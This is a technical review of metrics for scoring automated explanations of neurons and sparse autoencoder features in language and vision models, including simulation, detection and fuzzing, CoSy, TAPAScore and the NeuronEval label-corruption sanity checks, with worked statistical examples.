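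This probably lowered some of the audit's scores. In one published error, a neuron for "color-related words" was inactive on "magenta", a word that few ordinary excerpts contain. But other errors involved common words. A neuron for the word "most" was inactive in "She is the most talented artist", one for four-digit years was inactive on "2003", and one for reflexive pronouns was inactive on "herself". Weighting words by their frequency would not remove these errors, although it might show that the neurons usually do respond to those words in other sentences.

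GPT-3.5 also wrote a new short sentence around each phrase, while OpenAI's test excerpts came from the text used to train GPT-2 XL. If a neuron activates only in a particular context, such as "on" before a day of the week, the generated sentences may rarely contain that context. OpenAI had warned that even high-scoring explanations could do very poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text.

F1 can also change when only the number of sentences of each kind changes. Suppose a neuron is active on 60% of the phrases generated from its explanation, and the explanation fits 30% of the sequences in a corpus that activate the neuron. Precision measured on the generated phrases is then 0.60, and recall measured on the corpus sequences is 0.30. Pooling the two sets gives different values for precision and recall, which depend on the size of each set.

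| Generated phrases | Activating corpus sequences | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | Separate | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 20 | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| 20 | 20 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| 20 | 100 | 0.84 | 0.38 | 0.52 |

Recall goes up in the pooled sets because every generated phrase that activates the neuron counts as an activating input that fits the explanation. Precision goes up because every corpus sequence that fits the explanation is already known to activate the neuron.

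Huang and colleagues' formulas define precision and recall over a single set of inputs, which suggests that they pooled the two sets of sentences. If the sets were the same size, and the averages behaved like the results for one explanation, a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.50 would mean that the neurons were active on about 56% of the generated phrases and that only about 22% of the activating sequences fit the explanations. Using those two figures as precision and recall, each measured on its own set, would give an F1 of 0.32, so the audit's F1 of 0.56 would overstate how good the explanations are.

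### High F1 without information

A test set can also make F1 too high. Like the probe that always outputs "active", a judge who gives that answer for every item earns an F1 of 0.67 when half the items activate the neuron. In general, if the share of active items is b, the same answer earns

F1 = 2b / (1 + b)

Always answering "active" would give an F1 of 0.002 in ordinary text where a neuron is active on one token in 1,000. EleutherAI's detection test for sparse autoencoder features uses 50 activating passages and 20 non-activating ones, so the same strategy would have an F1 of 0.83 there. EleutherAI instead reports balanced accuracy, which would be 0.5 for this strategy, the same as for guessing.

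Correlation is undefined when the judge gives every item the same answer. If half of 100 items are active, and the judge correctly rejects one item and answers "active" to the other 99, F1 is still 0.67 but the correlation is 0.10, so correlation is the better warning sign here.

Testing an explanation on sentences generated from it, as the audit did, should penalize empty explanations, but pooling those sentences with corpus sequences removes much of the penalty. The explanation "any text" would generate phrases about anything, and most neurons would be inactive on nearly all of them, so its precision on those phrases alone would be close to zero. Now suppose the pool contains 20 generated phrases that all fail to activate the neuron and 20 corpus sequences that all activate it. "Any text" fits all 40, so it has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67, which is higher than the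 mean F1 for the explanations in the audit. Reporting precision and recall from separate sets avoids this problem.

These results make it risky to compare F1 scores across studies. The audit's F1 of 0.56 is low for a test where half the items are active, but it would be high for a neuron that rarely activates, tested on ordinary text.

### Choosing neurons by their scores

The narrow range of scores in the audit could hide a relationship between those scores and F1, which had a correlation of −0.1. Statisticians estimate the effect of a narrow range with the formula

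r′ = r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

where r is the correlation across the full range, r′ is the correlation within the selected group, and u is the standard deviation of the scores in the group divided by their standard deviation overall. If scores had a standard deviation of 0.20 among all neurons and 0.05 among the selected ones, u would be 0.25, and a correlation of 0.6 would shrink to 0.18.

That would still be a positive relationship, and if the true correlation were 0.18, a sample of 300 would almost never give −0.1 by chance. But the formula assumes that the relationship is equally strong throughout the range, and it is probably weaker near the top. In the token example, the same moderately broad explanation scored 1.00, 0.91 or 0.84 depending on whether the test happened to contain zero, one or two false positives. Differences of this size between explanations that score above 0.8 may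 be due only to which excerpts were drawn. The −0.1 is therefore weak evidence about whether scores predict F1 across all of OpenAI's neurons.

Picking the highest scores also picks lucky ones. The average score was about 0.16, and only 0.6% of explanations reached 0.8. If a neuron scores 0.85, its expected score on a fresh test is

0.16 + reliability × (0.85 − 0.16)

where reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between neurons. With a reliability of 0.9, the expected score is 0.78, so luck would account for little of the gap. With a reliability of 0.5 it is about 0.5.

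In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (July 2026), van der Ben, Roch and colleagues found almost no reliability in simulation scores. They repeatedly scored about 250 sparse autoencoder features in each of two language models, drawing new activating examples each time. They estimated the share of variance due to lasting differences between features at −0.02 in one model and −0.05 in the other (the estimate can fall slightly below zero). The top ten features in one draw overlapped with the top ten in another about as often as chance would predict, or less. When they kept the examples fixed and only reworded the explanations, reliability was 0.86 and 0.93.

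This suggests that the choice of examples can affect a simulation score far more than the wording of the explanation. But the result doesn't show how reliable OpenAI's scores are. Each new draw also produced a new explanation, so some of the variation comes from the explanations rather than the scoring. Reliability also depends on how much the units really differ. OpenAI's neurons ranged from ones that GPT-4 could not explain at all to ones that respond to a single word, and this wide range makes real differences easier to distinguish from noise.

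The audit tested no explanations with lower scores, so it can't show how much of the original ranking was luck. Its comparison with randomly paired neurons shows that the explanations were informative, but not that one scoring 0.9 is better than one scoring 0.4.

### Which causes the evidence supports

The audit found both precision errors and recall errors, and some of the possible causes could account for only one kind.

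| Possible cause | Errors it could account for | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Few random excerpts | Low precision, and missed meanings that are rare | Oikarinen and colleagues confirmed the effect of this sampling, but on other units |
| Threshold at zero | Low recall only | Huang and colleagues' learned cut-off raised F1 by 0.04 |
| Generated phrases and sentences | Low precision | Individual errors such as "magenta", with no measurement of their share |
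| Lucky high scores | Both | van der Ben and colleagues found unstable scores for other units |

Sampling is the best-supported explanation for the gap between correlation and F1, because it has a clear mechanism and experiments have demonstrated its effect. The evidence for the threshold is weaker, and the precision measured in the audit rules it out as the whole explanation. Nobody has measured how much of the gap comes from generated sentences or from scores that were high by chance.

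The two tests also used different judges, with GPT-4 simulating activations on a scale while reading the whole excerpt and GPT-3.5 deciding whether a short phrase fit the explanation. GPT-4 might have guessed correctly from context that a neuron for "days of the week" would respond more strongly after "on", and that guess would have raised the explanation's correlation score.

Researchers could separate at least some causes of the gap using OpenAI's published files, which contain real and simulated activations for the same tokens. For the 300 audited explanations, they could convert both sets of activations to zeros and ones and calculate F1 on the original excerpts. If F1 stayed low, the cause would have to be the strength of the activations or the choice of threshold. If F1 were high, the remaining possible causes would be the audit's new inputs, its different judge and luck in selecting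 the explanations. Scoring the same explanations on enough new random text to include their rare false positives would then show how much the original ten excerpts had missed.

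## Classification tests for language models and correlation tests for vision models from 2024

Before 2024, researchers mostly scored explanations of language-model neurons by correlation and explanations of vision-model neurons by yes-or-no matches, such as the IoU in Network Dissection. Starting in 2024, language researchers adopted yes-or-no tests because sparse autoencoders had given them millions of features to score, and a yes-or-no judgement takes much less compute than simulating an activation for every token. Vision researchers began to simulate activations over whole datasets and score explanations by correlation, because they had learned that the images that activate a neuron most strongly account for little of its behaviour.

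### Detection and fuzzing

In July 2024, EleutherAI proposed treating an explanation as a classifier that separates text on which a feature is active from text on which it isn't. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues expanded this work in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*.

In detection, a judge model reads the explanation and five passages in random order, and answers 1 or 0 for each passage as a whole. In fuzzing, some tokens in the passages are marked, and the judge counts a passage as correctly marked only if every marked token fits the explanation.

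The prompts for both tests include solved examples. One set uses an explanation about American football positions, "specifically the tight end position".

| Passage | Detection answer | Tokens marked for fuzzing | Fuzzing answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriots tight end Rob Gronkowski | Yes | "tight end" | Correct |
| LSU defensive end Isaiah Washington | No | "defensive", "to the" | Incorrect |
| A team's line, with its tackles and guard | Yes | "line", "tackle", "tackle", "guard" | Correct |
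| Months in *The Lord of the Rings* | No | Not used | Not used |
| Coaches of an offensive line | Not used | "about", "men" | Incorrect |

Another fuzzing example counts the "end" of "Defensive end" as correctly marked, although the detection answer for a passage about a defensive end is no. The solved examples thus show the judge both readings of "specifically", a word that was also ambiguous in OpenAI's explanations.

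For fuzzing, EleutherAI sorted a feature's activating passages into ten groups by activation strength and took seven from each. It marked the active tokens in five of the seven and randomly chosen inactive tokens in the other two. EleutherAI noticed its judge was very bad at recognising the wrongly marked passages, and found this worrying because random marks should be easy to spot. In 2026, researchers found flaws in this way of constructing the test.

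Paulo and colleagues used 100 activating and 100 non-activating examples per feature, so plain accuracy and balanced accuracy are the same. Explanations taken at random from other features had a median accuracy of 0.51 on both fuzzing and detection. Explanations of an untrained autoencoder's features had medians of 0.55 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection. For trained features, the medians were 0.76 and 0.74, about halfway between guessing and a perfect score.

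### Why they moved away from simulation

Simulation requires a prediction for every token, and OpenAI's prompt format makes the input several times longer. Paulo and colleagues estimated the cost of scoring features on 100 passages each, with the open model Llama 3.1 70B as the judge.

| Test | Input tokens per feature | Cost per 100,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 17,000 | $588 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | $676 |
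| Simulation, all tokens at once | 104,900 | $3,600 |
| Simulation, token by token | 496,900 | $18,700 |

The all-at-once version needs the model's probabilities for the tokens in the prompt, which the providers of the best closed models don't supply. Researchers without a local model would therefore have to pay for the token-by-token version. Llama and the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave similar detection and fuzzing scores, but Claude gave higher simulation scores. A cheap judge therefore seems good enough for the new tests but perhaps not for simulation, so the saving may be larger than the table shows.

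Paulo and colleagues also argue that a yes-or-no test loses little information about a sparse feature. A predictor that outputs the feature's average active value when it expects activity, and zero otherwise, could capture most of the variance. Whether it does depends on how much the active values differ among themselves. If they have mean μ and standard deviation s, and the feature is rarely active, a perfect yes-or-no predictor captures a share of the variance of about

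μ² / (μ² + s²)

When s is half of μ, the share is 80% and the correlation is 0.89, but these fall to 50% and 0.71 when s equals μ. The sizes of the activations can therefore still matter even when activations are rare.

The third objection to simulation is its bias towards broad explanations, but detection has the same weakness if its inactive passages are chosen at random. Suppose a feature is active in 0.1% of passages, and its explanation fits all of those and another 0.9% of passages. The explanation's precision in ordinary text is 0.1, but its balanced accuracy in detection would be about 0.995 because it would be wrong about fewer than one in 100 inactive passages.

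EleutherAI acknowledged this and suggested choosing inactive passages in which a similar feature is active. Two features count as similar if the autoencoder writes them back into the model in nearly parallel directions. For the feature that responds to "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", these passages are much more likely than random text to contain "stop" in the wrong context. EleutherAI left its first results in an appendix because they did not properly account for features that are active together. Paulo and colleagues cite later work in which many explanations failed to distinguish a feature from its close neighbours.

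EleutherAI also had a model write ten passages from each explanation and counted how many activated the feature. For a significant fraction of 300 explanations, none did. As in the 2023 audit, writing new text from the explanation exposed errors that tests on random text tend to miss. But passages could also fail to activate the feature because the model wrote them poorly or because the explanation left out necessary context.

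### Agreement with simulation and with people

Paulo and colleagues also tried two tests that rank passages and score the explanation by the AUROC of the ranking. The embedding test, which takes even less compute than detection, uses a small model to turn the explanation and the passages into vectors, then ranks the passages by their similarity to the explanation. The surprisal test ranks passages by how much more probability a language model assigns to each one after the explanation than after a generic description. In an intruder test, a judge sees several passages, all but one of which activate the feature, and picks the odd one out. This test needs no explanation, so it measures whether the feature has a recognisable theme rather than whether a particular text describes it.

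Paulo and colleagues compared the new scores with simulation scores for 800 explanations. For 81, they also compared the new scores with human ratings of how well the explanation fit individual passages, on a four-point scale from "not related" to a full description of the active tokens. The table gives Spearman correlations, which compare rankings.

| Test | With simulation | With human ratings |
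|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Detection | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| Embedding | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Surprisal | 0.15 | 0.34 |
| Simulation | | 0.60 |

Fuzzing agrees best with both simulation and human ratings. It resembles simulation because, for a sparse feature, predicting activations mostly means finding the few tokens where the feature is active. The human ratings are weaker evidence than they appear. The rating scale seems to be meant for passages where the feature is active, so people using it could hardly penalise an explanation that also fits inactive text.

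The same explanation can score high on one test and low on another. An explanation describing verbs that link a subject to further information scored 0.90 on fuzzing, where the judge saw "is" marked and recognised it as such a verb, but 0.43 on detection, because almost any sentence contains a verb of this kind. Another explanation, describing web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation. The simulator had to predict which parts of the address activate the feature, while the fuzzing judge only had to tell marked addresses from other marked text. This explanation could therefore help someone find passages with such addresses, but not predict token activations.

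### Explanations from strong and weak activations

OpenAI had written its explanations from the excerpts that activated each neuron most strongly. Paulo and colleagues compared this with drawing examples at random from all of a feature's activations, or in equal numbers from ten groups divided by activation strength. They then tested the explanations on examples from all ten groups.

Explanations based on the strongest examples were better at rejecting inactive text, but they missed more of the weaker activations. On average they scored lower than explanations based on the whole range of activations. Paulo and colleagues point out that a test on the strongest activations alone would not show this, because its examples come from the same part of the range as the explanation's.

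For one feature, an explanation based on the top examples described buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. An explanation based on examples from the whole range also covered "buff" and the television character Buffy. The broader explanation scored 0.95 on fuzzing and 0.93 on detection, compared with 0.80 and 0.74 for the narrower one. The feature seems to respond to a string of letters, and the strongest examples happened to share a meaning.

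Sampling examples from a wider range of activations can also hide a pattern. For a feature about food and leftovers, the explanation based on the top examples scored 0.89 on both fuzzing and detection. The explanation based on examples from the whole range vaguely described tokens near prepositions and articles, and it scored 0.57 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection, barely better than chance. An explanation has to predict weak activations too, but including them can make it harder for the explainer model to find what the strong ones have in common.

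### Transluce's trained simulators

Some researchers working on language models continued to use simulation. Choi and colleagues at Transluce made it more efficient by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to output a whole number from 0 to 10 for each token, given a description and a passage. For the description "phrases indicating due dates", it learns to predict the neuron's recorded activations across "Submissions are due September 1st". The trained model needs no solved examples or placeholder tokens, so its input is short.

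Accurate descriptions would make the best training data, but people would have to write them. Choi and colleagues worked around this in two stages:

1. They trained a first simulator on descriptions drawn at random from the candidates that a language model had written for about 2,100 neurons.
2. They used that simulator to pick the best candidate for each of another 2,000 neurons, and trained the final simulator on those.

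The scores depended heavily on the choice of simulator. On 100 neurons, the automated descriptions averaged 0.61 and a human expert's averaged 0.55 with the trained simulator. With Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a much larger model prompted in OpenAI's style, the averages were only 0.38 and 0.34. The automated descriptions scored higher with both simulators, but the gap between the simulators was several times larger than the gap between the two sets of descriptions.

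A trained simulator may give higher scores because it interprets the descriptions more accurately, or because it has learned links between wordings and activations that a person would not recognise, a risk that Choi and colleagues raise. Both explanations fit the finding that the expert's descriptions scored lower on 75 of the 100 neurons, even though the expert could revise them against the trained simulator's score and averaged three attempts per neuron.

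Choi and colleagues also put the descriptions into a tool for investigating the model's mistakes. After early experiments with the tool, they concluded that they needed a score based on precision, because someone who adjusts a neuron needs to know about related contexts in which it is inactive. They had kept correlation scoring, but their concern was the same one that had led EleutherAI to adopt classification.

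### Linear Explanations and simulation for images

In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024), Oikarinen and Weng first measured how much of a neuron's effect comes from the images that activate it most. They set each neuron of the image classifier ResNet-50 to zero in turn and recorded the change in accuracy and loss on 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a collection labelled with 1,000 classes.

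| Images, from the strongest activation down | Average share of the neuron's effect |
|---|---|
| Top 15 images, as used by MILAN | 0.26% |
| Top 100 images | 1.5% |
| Top 10% | 31% |
| Top 50% | 77% |

Each top image matters more than an average one, but there are so few of them that most of the effect comes from the other images. An explanation that covers only the strongest activations therefore misses most of what these neurons do. This may not hold for the GPT-2 XL neurons in the 2023 audit.

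Oikarinen and Weng explain a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as "w₁ × dog + w₂ × pet". The simulated activation on image x is

s(x) = Σ wᵢ × P(cᵢ | x)

where P(cᵢ | x) is the estimated probability that image x shows concept cᵢ. The estimates come from SigLIP, a model trained to judge whether an image and a text belong together. It judges each pair separately, so it can give a high probability to "dog" and "grass" for the same photograph. Oikarinen and Weng adjusted two parameters so that SigLIP's outputs matched the human labels on ImageNet as closely as possible.

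To find the weights, they fitted a regression that favours few concepts, then built a short list one concept at a time. They kept a concept only if it raised the correlation on separate images by more than 0.02, and used at most ten concepts per neuron.

They scored each explanation by the Pearson correlation between s(x) and the neuron's average activation over each image. The simulator was a different SigLIP model from the one used to help find the explanations, because a misunderstanding shared by the two models would raise the score. The test used every image in a held-out set (10,000 for ImageNet), with no extra top-activating images, so it corresponds to OpenAI's harder test, which used only random text. A test this large is practical because SigLIP processes each image only once, regardless of how many explanations are scored.

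The table shows the average correlation for neurons near the end of each network. CLIP-Dissect is an earlier method that uses an image-text model to find a concept for the images that activate a neuron most strongly. The last two columns are for linear explanations, the first with concepts from dataset labels and the second with concepts from SigLIP.

| Network and training images | Network Dissection | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | Linear, labels | Linear, SigLIP |
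|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| ResNet-18, Places365 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | | | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | | | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| ViT-L/32, ImageNet | | | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.22 |

The linear explanations have some built-in advantages. They use several concepts (4.7 on average for ResNet-50 with SigLIP), and the search picks those concepts by how well they predict activations, which is also what the test measures. The older methods were designed to describe only the highest activations. For example, one ResNet-50 neuron responds most strongly to snow and skiing and more weakly to dog-like animals. The older methods described only the snow, while the linear explanation included both.

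Explanations also scored higher when the models used to explain and to simulate were related. When Oikarinen and Weng replaced the simulator with CLIP, an image-text model from a different family, the correlation scores of the SigLIP explanations for ResNet-50 fell from 0.38 to 0.30, while CLIP-Dissect's fell only from 0.19 to 0.17. The linear explanations still scored highest.

The ablation scores for ResNet-50 were much lower, averaging 0.07 out of 1 for the SigLIP explanations and about 0.02 or less for the older methods. Across explanations, the ablation score rose roughly with the square of the correlation, which is the share of variance that the best-fitting line accounts for. So even the better explanations leave out most of what the rest of the network uses.

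Scores were also lower in earlier layers, at 0.22 to 0.27 in the first three groups of layers in ResNet-50. Oikarinen and Weng think that early neurons are harder to describe and that their test suits those neurons less well. The test simulates one number per image, so it can't use the position of an edge or a patch of colour.

### CoSy and images made from the explanation

Other vision researchers used generated inputs, as Huang and colleagues had for text. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues introduced *CoSy* in 2024 to score explanations that no labelled dataset covers. A text-to-image model generates pictures of what the explanation describes, and the network processes these and a control set of ordinary photographs. If the explanation is good, the generated pictures should activate the neuron more strongly than the photographs do.

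CoSy gives two scores. AUC is the share of pairs, each made up of one control and one generated image, in which the generated image has the higher activation. The mean activation difference, or MAD, is

MAD = (mean on generated images − mean on controls) / standard deviation on controls

Suppose a neuron's activations are 0, 1, 1 and 2 on four control images and 1.5, 3 and 4 on three generated images. The generated image has the higher activation in 11 of the 12 possible generated-control pairs, so AUC is 0.92. The mean activation is 2.83 on the generated images and 1 on the controls, and the controls' standard deviation is 0.82, so MAD is 2.2. If the strongest activation were 40 instead of 4, AUC would not change but MAD would rise to 16.9. AUC measures how reliably images of the concept activate the neuron more than control images do, and MAD also measures how much more.

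Kopf and colleagues checked the method on output neurons, whose correct explanation is the name of the class they predict. In ResNet-18, the correct names had an average AUC of 0.98 and an average MAD of 6.46, compared with 0.47 and −0.11 for random names. Generated images activated these neurons slightly more than real photographs of the same class, but the two ranges overlapped heavily. Close-up prompts worked better for objects, and plainer ones worked better for scenes.

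They then compared existing explanation methods and found large differences in quality. Explanations of lower layers were generally less accurate than those of higher layers, as in Oikarinen and Weng's results.

Output neurons for single classes are an easy case, because almost none of the control images show the neuron's class. The control set is a balanced selection from the network's training classes, so it will contain many images that fit an explanation naming a broader concept. CoSy doesn't label these images, so the explanation's score drops when the neuron correctly responds to them.

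Suppose a neuron responds equally to all animals, and 40% of the control images show animals, including 10% that show dogs. Generated images of animals activate the neuron more strongly than every control image without an animal, but more strongly than only about half of those with one. The AUC for "animal" is therefore 0.6 + 0.4 / 2 = 0.80, even though the explanation is perfect. The explanation "dog" gets the same score, because generated images of dogs activate the neuron just as strongly.

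| Explanation | Recall | AUC, all controls | AUC, without controls that fit the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| animal | 1 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| dog | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

Removing the controls that fit the explanation distinguishes the two explanations, because "dog" is still penalised for the other animals that activate the neuron. This requires labelling the controls, which CoSy was designed to avoid. Without labels, CoSy tends to be lenient towards narrow explanations, whereas tests on a neuron's top inputs are lenient towards broad ones.

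MAD is even more sensitive to how common the concept is. If a neuron's activation is 1 on every image that fits the concept and 0 on all others, and a share q of the controls fit the concept, a perfect explanation gets a MAD of about √((1 − q) / q). This is 31.6 for a concept that fits one control in 1,000, but 1.2 for one that fits 40% of them.

Vision researchers still use CoSy. *LINE* (2026), a method in which a language model refines an explanation over several rounds, uses CoSy as a benchmark, with control images from ImageNet or Places365. LINE also generates images while it searches for an explanation, so its explanations may score higher because CoSy tests them on the kind of image that helped produce them.

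### Human annotations and edited images

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (June 2026), Klotz, Dantas and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the outputs of two vision models and matched the features to human labels from two datasets. One contains images of birds annotated for 312 attributes, such as belly pattern. The other, COCO, contains images of everyday scenes labelled with 80 kinds of object. As in Network Dissection, the annotated concept serves as the explanation.

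A feature counts as active on an image if its activation is above zero, and its match with a concept is the F1 between its activity and the labels. Because an autoencoder may split one concept among several features, Klotz and colleagues also combined up to three of them:

1. Pick the feature that best matches the concept's labels.
2. Set aside the labelled images on which that feature is active, and pick the feature that best matches the rest.
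3. Count the group as active when any of its features is, and stop when another feature no longer raises the F1.

The combined features matched the labels better than single features in every type of autoencoder. Combining features works when each one covers some instances of a concept and little else. The paper's example of a split concept, a "striped belly" divided into one feature for stripes and one for bellies, doesn't meet this condition, because a group that is active on either stripes or bellies would also be active on striped wings and plain bellies.

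They recommend using F0.5, a variant of F1 that gives more weight to precision, to pick features. They treat the feature as a classifier for the concept, so their precision is the explanation's recall. Swapping precision and recall changes F0.5 but not F1.

A feature can match a label without responding to the thing itself. One that responds to open water might match "boat", for example. To test for this, Klotz and colleagues used an image-editing model to make pairs of pictures that differ in one respect. In 2,933 bird pairs, one attribute changes, such as a plain breast becoming spotted. In 2,534 COCO pairs, one kind of object disappears. The score, called TAPAScore, is

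TAPAScore = average change for the added concept − average change for the removed concept

The change for a pair is 1 if the matched group turns on, −1 if it turns off and 0 otherwise. If the added attribute's group turns on in 30% of pairs and off in 5%, its average change is 0.25. If the removed attribute's group turns off in 20% and on in 5%, its average change is −0.15. The score is the first average minus the second, or 0.40. COCO edits only remove things, so the average for added attributes is 0 and the highest possible score is 1, compared with 2 for the birds.

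Both F1 and TAPAScore were clearly higher for trained autoencoders than for an untrained one or for random activations, but they didn't always agree. In one common type of autoencoder trained on the birds, F1 kept rising as the number of features grew to 2,048, while the response to edits peaked early and then fell sharply. Across all the bird autoencoders, F1 and TAPAScore were positively correlated. In COCO, they were almost uncorrelated for combined features and negatively correlated for single features.

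A high F1 score on ordinary photographs is therefore weak evidence that a feature responds to the labelled concept, at least in scenes where objects often appear together. Klotz and colleagues recommend reporting both scores and using autoencoders of moderate size.

The edited images contain errors. People checked every COCO pair that Klotz and colleagues kept, and rejected 36% of the pairs that had passed an automatic check, mostly because part of the object was still visible. For the birds, people inspected only the pairs that the automatic check had flagged, and Klotz and colleagues estimate that about 10% of the others are faulty. The labels also limit both scores, because a feature that clearly responds to something nobody annotated can't match any label.

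### Comparing scores from the two domains

By 2026, researchers in both fields were using both kinds of test, but the data behind the scores still differed.

| | Language models | Vision models |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of scoring | Token in simulation and fuzzing, passage in detection | Pixel in Network Dissection, whole image in most later tests |
| Source of labels | Usually a language model | Human annotations, an image-text model or the prompt for a generated image |
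| Base rates | Below 0.1% for most sparse autoencoder features | From under 1% to nearly every image |
| Usual threshold | Zero for features, none for simulation | A top share of activations, zero for features, or none for correlation |
| Generated inputs | New sentences or passages | New images, or one change to a real image |
| A high score can mean | The explanation separates active text from random text | The concept's presence predicts the image's average activation, or generated examples activate the unit |

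The base rates differ partly because of how researchers combine many activations into one value. If a neuron has a 10% chance of being active at each position in a 7 × 7 grid, independently of the others, its average is above zero on 99.4% of images. A threshold at zero would be useless for this neuron, although it works for a sparse feature. Base rates also vary among vision features. The autoencoders in the annotation study mostly kept 32 features active per image, so the average feature was active on 25% of images in an autoencoder with 128 features and on 0.8% in one with 4,096.

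Base rates can change an explanation's score even when its error rates stay the same, for example when it always fits 90% of the inputs that activate a unit and 1% of those that don't.

| Share of test inputs that activate the unit | Balanced accuracy | F1 | Correlation on yes-or-no data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.945 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| 20% | 0.945 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| 0.1% | 0.945 | 0.15 | 0.27 |

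Two explanations with identical error rates can therefore have very different F1 scores, such as 0.93 for a common visual concept and 0.15 for a rare feature in ordinary text. Their balanced accuracy would be the same, but it would not show that the second explanation is usually wrong when it predicts activity.

Equal correlations can be just as misleading. The linear explanations of ResNet-50 averaged 0.38, as did Transluce's automated descriptions when scored with the prompted simulator. The ResNet-50 score compares average activations over 10,000 ordinary photographs, using a weighted list of concepts. The Transluce score compares activations token by token in 25 excerpts per neuron, 20 of them chosen because they activate it strongly. The language descriptions would probably score lower on ordinary text alone, as OpenAI's did. Token-by-token scoring also penalizes them for predicting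 the right passage but the wrong word, an error that cannot occur when each image has a single activation.

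## Sanity checks on the metrics in 2025

Before 2025, researchers who scored explanations seldom said why they had chosen one metric over another. In a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, Oikarinen and colleagues tested the 18 metrics in their framework, NeuronEval. For each metric, they took explanations they knew or assumed to be right, corrupted the labels, and checked whether the scores went down.

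### Deleting and adding labels

The missing-labels test changes each 1 in the correct labels to 0 with a probability of one half. The remaining labels describe too narrow a concept, as if someone had explained a neuron for cats as "black cats". The extra-labels test changes randomly chosen 0s to 1s until the number of 1s has roughly doubled, as if someone had explained a neuron for dogs as "animals".

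If m of the n inputs fit the concept, each of the others gets a label with probability m / (n − m). In the "pets" example, m is 3 and n is 6, so every remaining image gets a label and the list becomes the one for "animal". Deleting labels instead could leave the list for "dog" or "cat".

A score counts as dropping if it falls by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. Oikarinen and colleagues rescaled metrics with other ranges, so a correlation of r became (r + 1) / 2. A metric's result is the share of units whose score drops. To pass, a metric needs a share above 90% on both tests, with real units and with simulated ideal ones.

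### Rare concepts on an ideal neuron

The ideal neuron is active on every input that fits the concept and on no others. When the concept is common, most metrics give it a clearly lower score whether labels are added or deleted, though adding labels doesn't lower recall and deleting them doesn't lower precision. To test rarer concepts, the researchers simulated base rates from about 50% down to 0.01%, with 500,000 inputs each time.

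At a base rate of 0.1%, the neuron is active on 500 inputs, and the extra-labels test adds about 500 wrong labels. Precision falls from 1 to 0.5 and F1 from 1 to 0.67. But accuracy, the share of inputs on which label and activity agree, falls only from 1 to 0.999, because 499,000 true negatives are still correct. With γ for the base rate, the drops are

accuracy: γ

AUC and balanced accuracy: γ / (2(1 − γ))

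F1: 1/3

AUC here is the same measure as AUROC, and with yes-or-no labels it equals balanced accuracy. For a rare concept, correlation approaches √(precision × recall), so corrupting the labels lowers it from 1 to √0.5, or about 0.71. This is a drop of 0.29, or 0.146 after rescaling.

| Base rate | Accuracy | AUC | F1 | Correlation | Correlation, top-and-random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.056 | 0.33 | 0.167 | 0.029 |
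| 1% | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.33 | 0.148 | 0.003 |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.33 | 0.147 | 0.0002 |
| 0.01% | 0.0001 | 0.00005 | 0.33 | 0.146 | 0.0000 |

(The published simulation puts the drops in AUC about half as high again, but they shrink at the same rate.)

The last column uses top-and-random sampling, with 25 inputs from the top 0.2% of activations and 25 random ones. The wrong labels are all on inactive inputs, so they can lower the score only if one of them is among the 25 random inputs. The chance of that is 1 − (1 − γ)²⁵, where γ is the base rate. This is 93% at a base rate of 10%, 22% at 1% and 2.5% at 0.1%. In the simulation, the score dropped in 92.8%, 22.6% and 2.7% of runs at these base rates.

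Other metrics have similar trouble with the missing-labels test. Deleting half the labels of a concept with a base rate of 0.1% leaves 250 labelled inputs, all of them active. The other 499,750 inputs now include 250 active ones, too few to raise their average activation noticeably, so the mean activation difference (MAD) hardly changes. Accuracy again drops by a fraction of the base rate, while F1 drops by a third and correlation by 0.146 after rescaling, as when labels are added.

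In some borderline cases, whether a metric passes depends on the 0.001 cut-off. Balanced accuracy drops by about half the base rate in the extra-labels test, so it would fail for an ideal neuron that detects one of 1,000 equally common classes (a drop of 0.0005) but pass for one that detects one of 365 such classes (0.0014). Oikarinen and colleagues argue that the exact cut-off doesn't matter, because such a metric fails at any cut-off once the concept is rare enough, while F1 never does.

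### Results on real units

The researchers ran both tests in eight settings, using the datasets' own labels. For output neurons, the correct concept is the class or token that the neuron predicts. For the bird units, it is the attribute that the unit was trained to detect, such as wing colour. The two groups of hidden neurons have no known concept, so the researchers gave each neuron the label with the highest IoU, counting the top 0.5% of its activations as active. This favours F1 and IoU in those two settings, because the starting explanation already has the highest IoU.

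The middle columns show the share of units for which top-and-random correlation dropped. The last column counts the metrics above 90% on both tests in that setting.

| Setting | Units | Missing labels | Extra labels | Metrics passing, of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16, ImageNet | 1,400 output neurons | 98% | 45% | 7 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 2,048 hidden neurons | 85% | 51% | 6 |
| ResNet-18, Places365 | 365 output neurons | 95% | 49% | 4 |
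| ResNet-18, Places365 | 512 hidden neurons | 83% | 51% | 7 |
| Concept network, birds | 112 concept neurons | 99% | 93% | 14 |
| Linear probe on CLIP, birds | 112 attribute detectors | 98% | 94% | 12 |
| GPT-2 small, web text | 500 output neurons | 69% | 48% | 6 |
| GPT-2 XL, web text | 500 output neurons | 75% | 51% | 6 |

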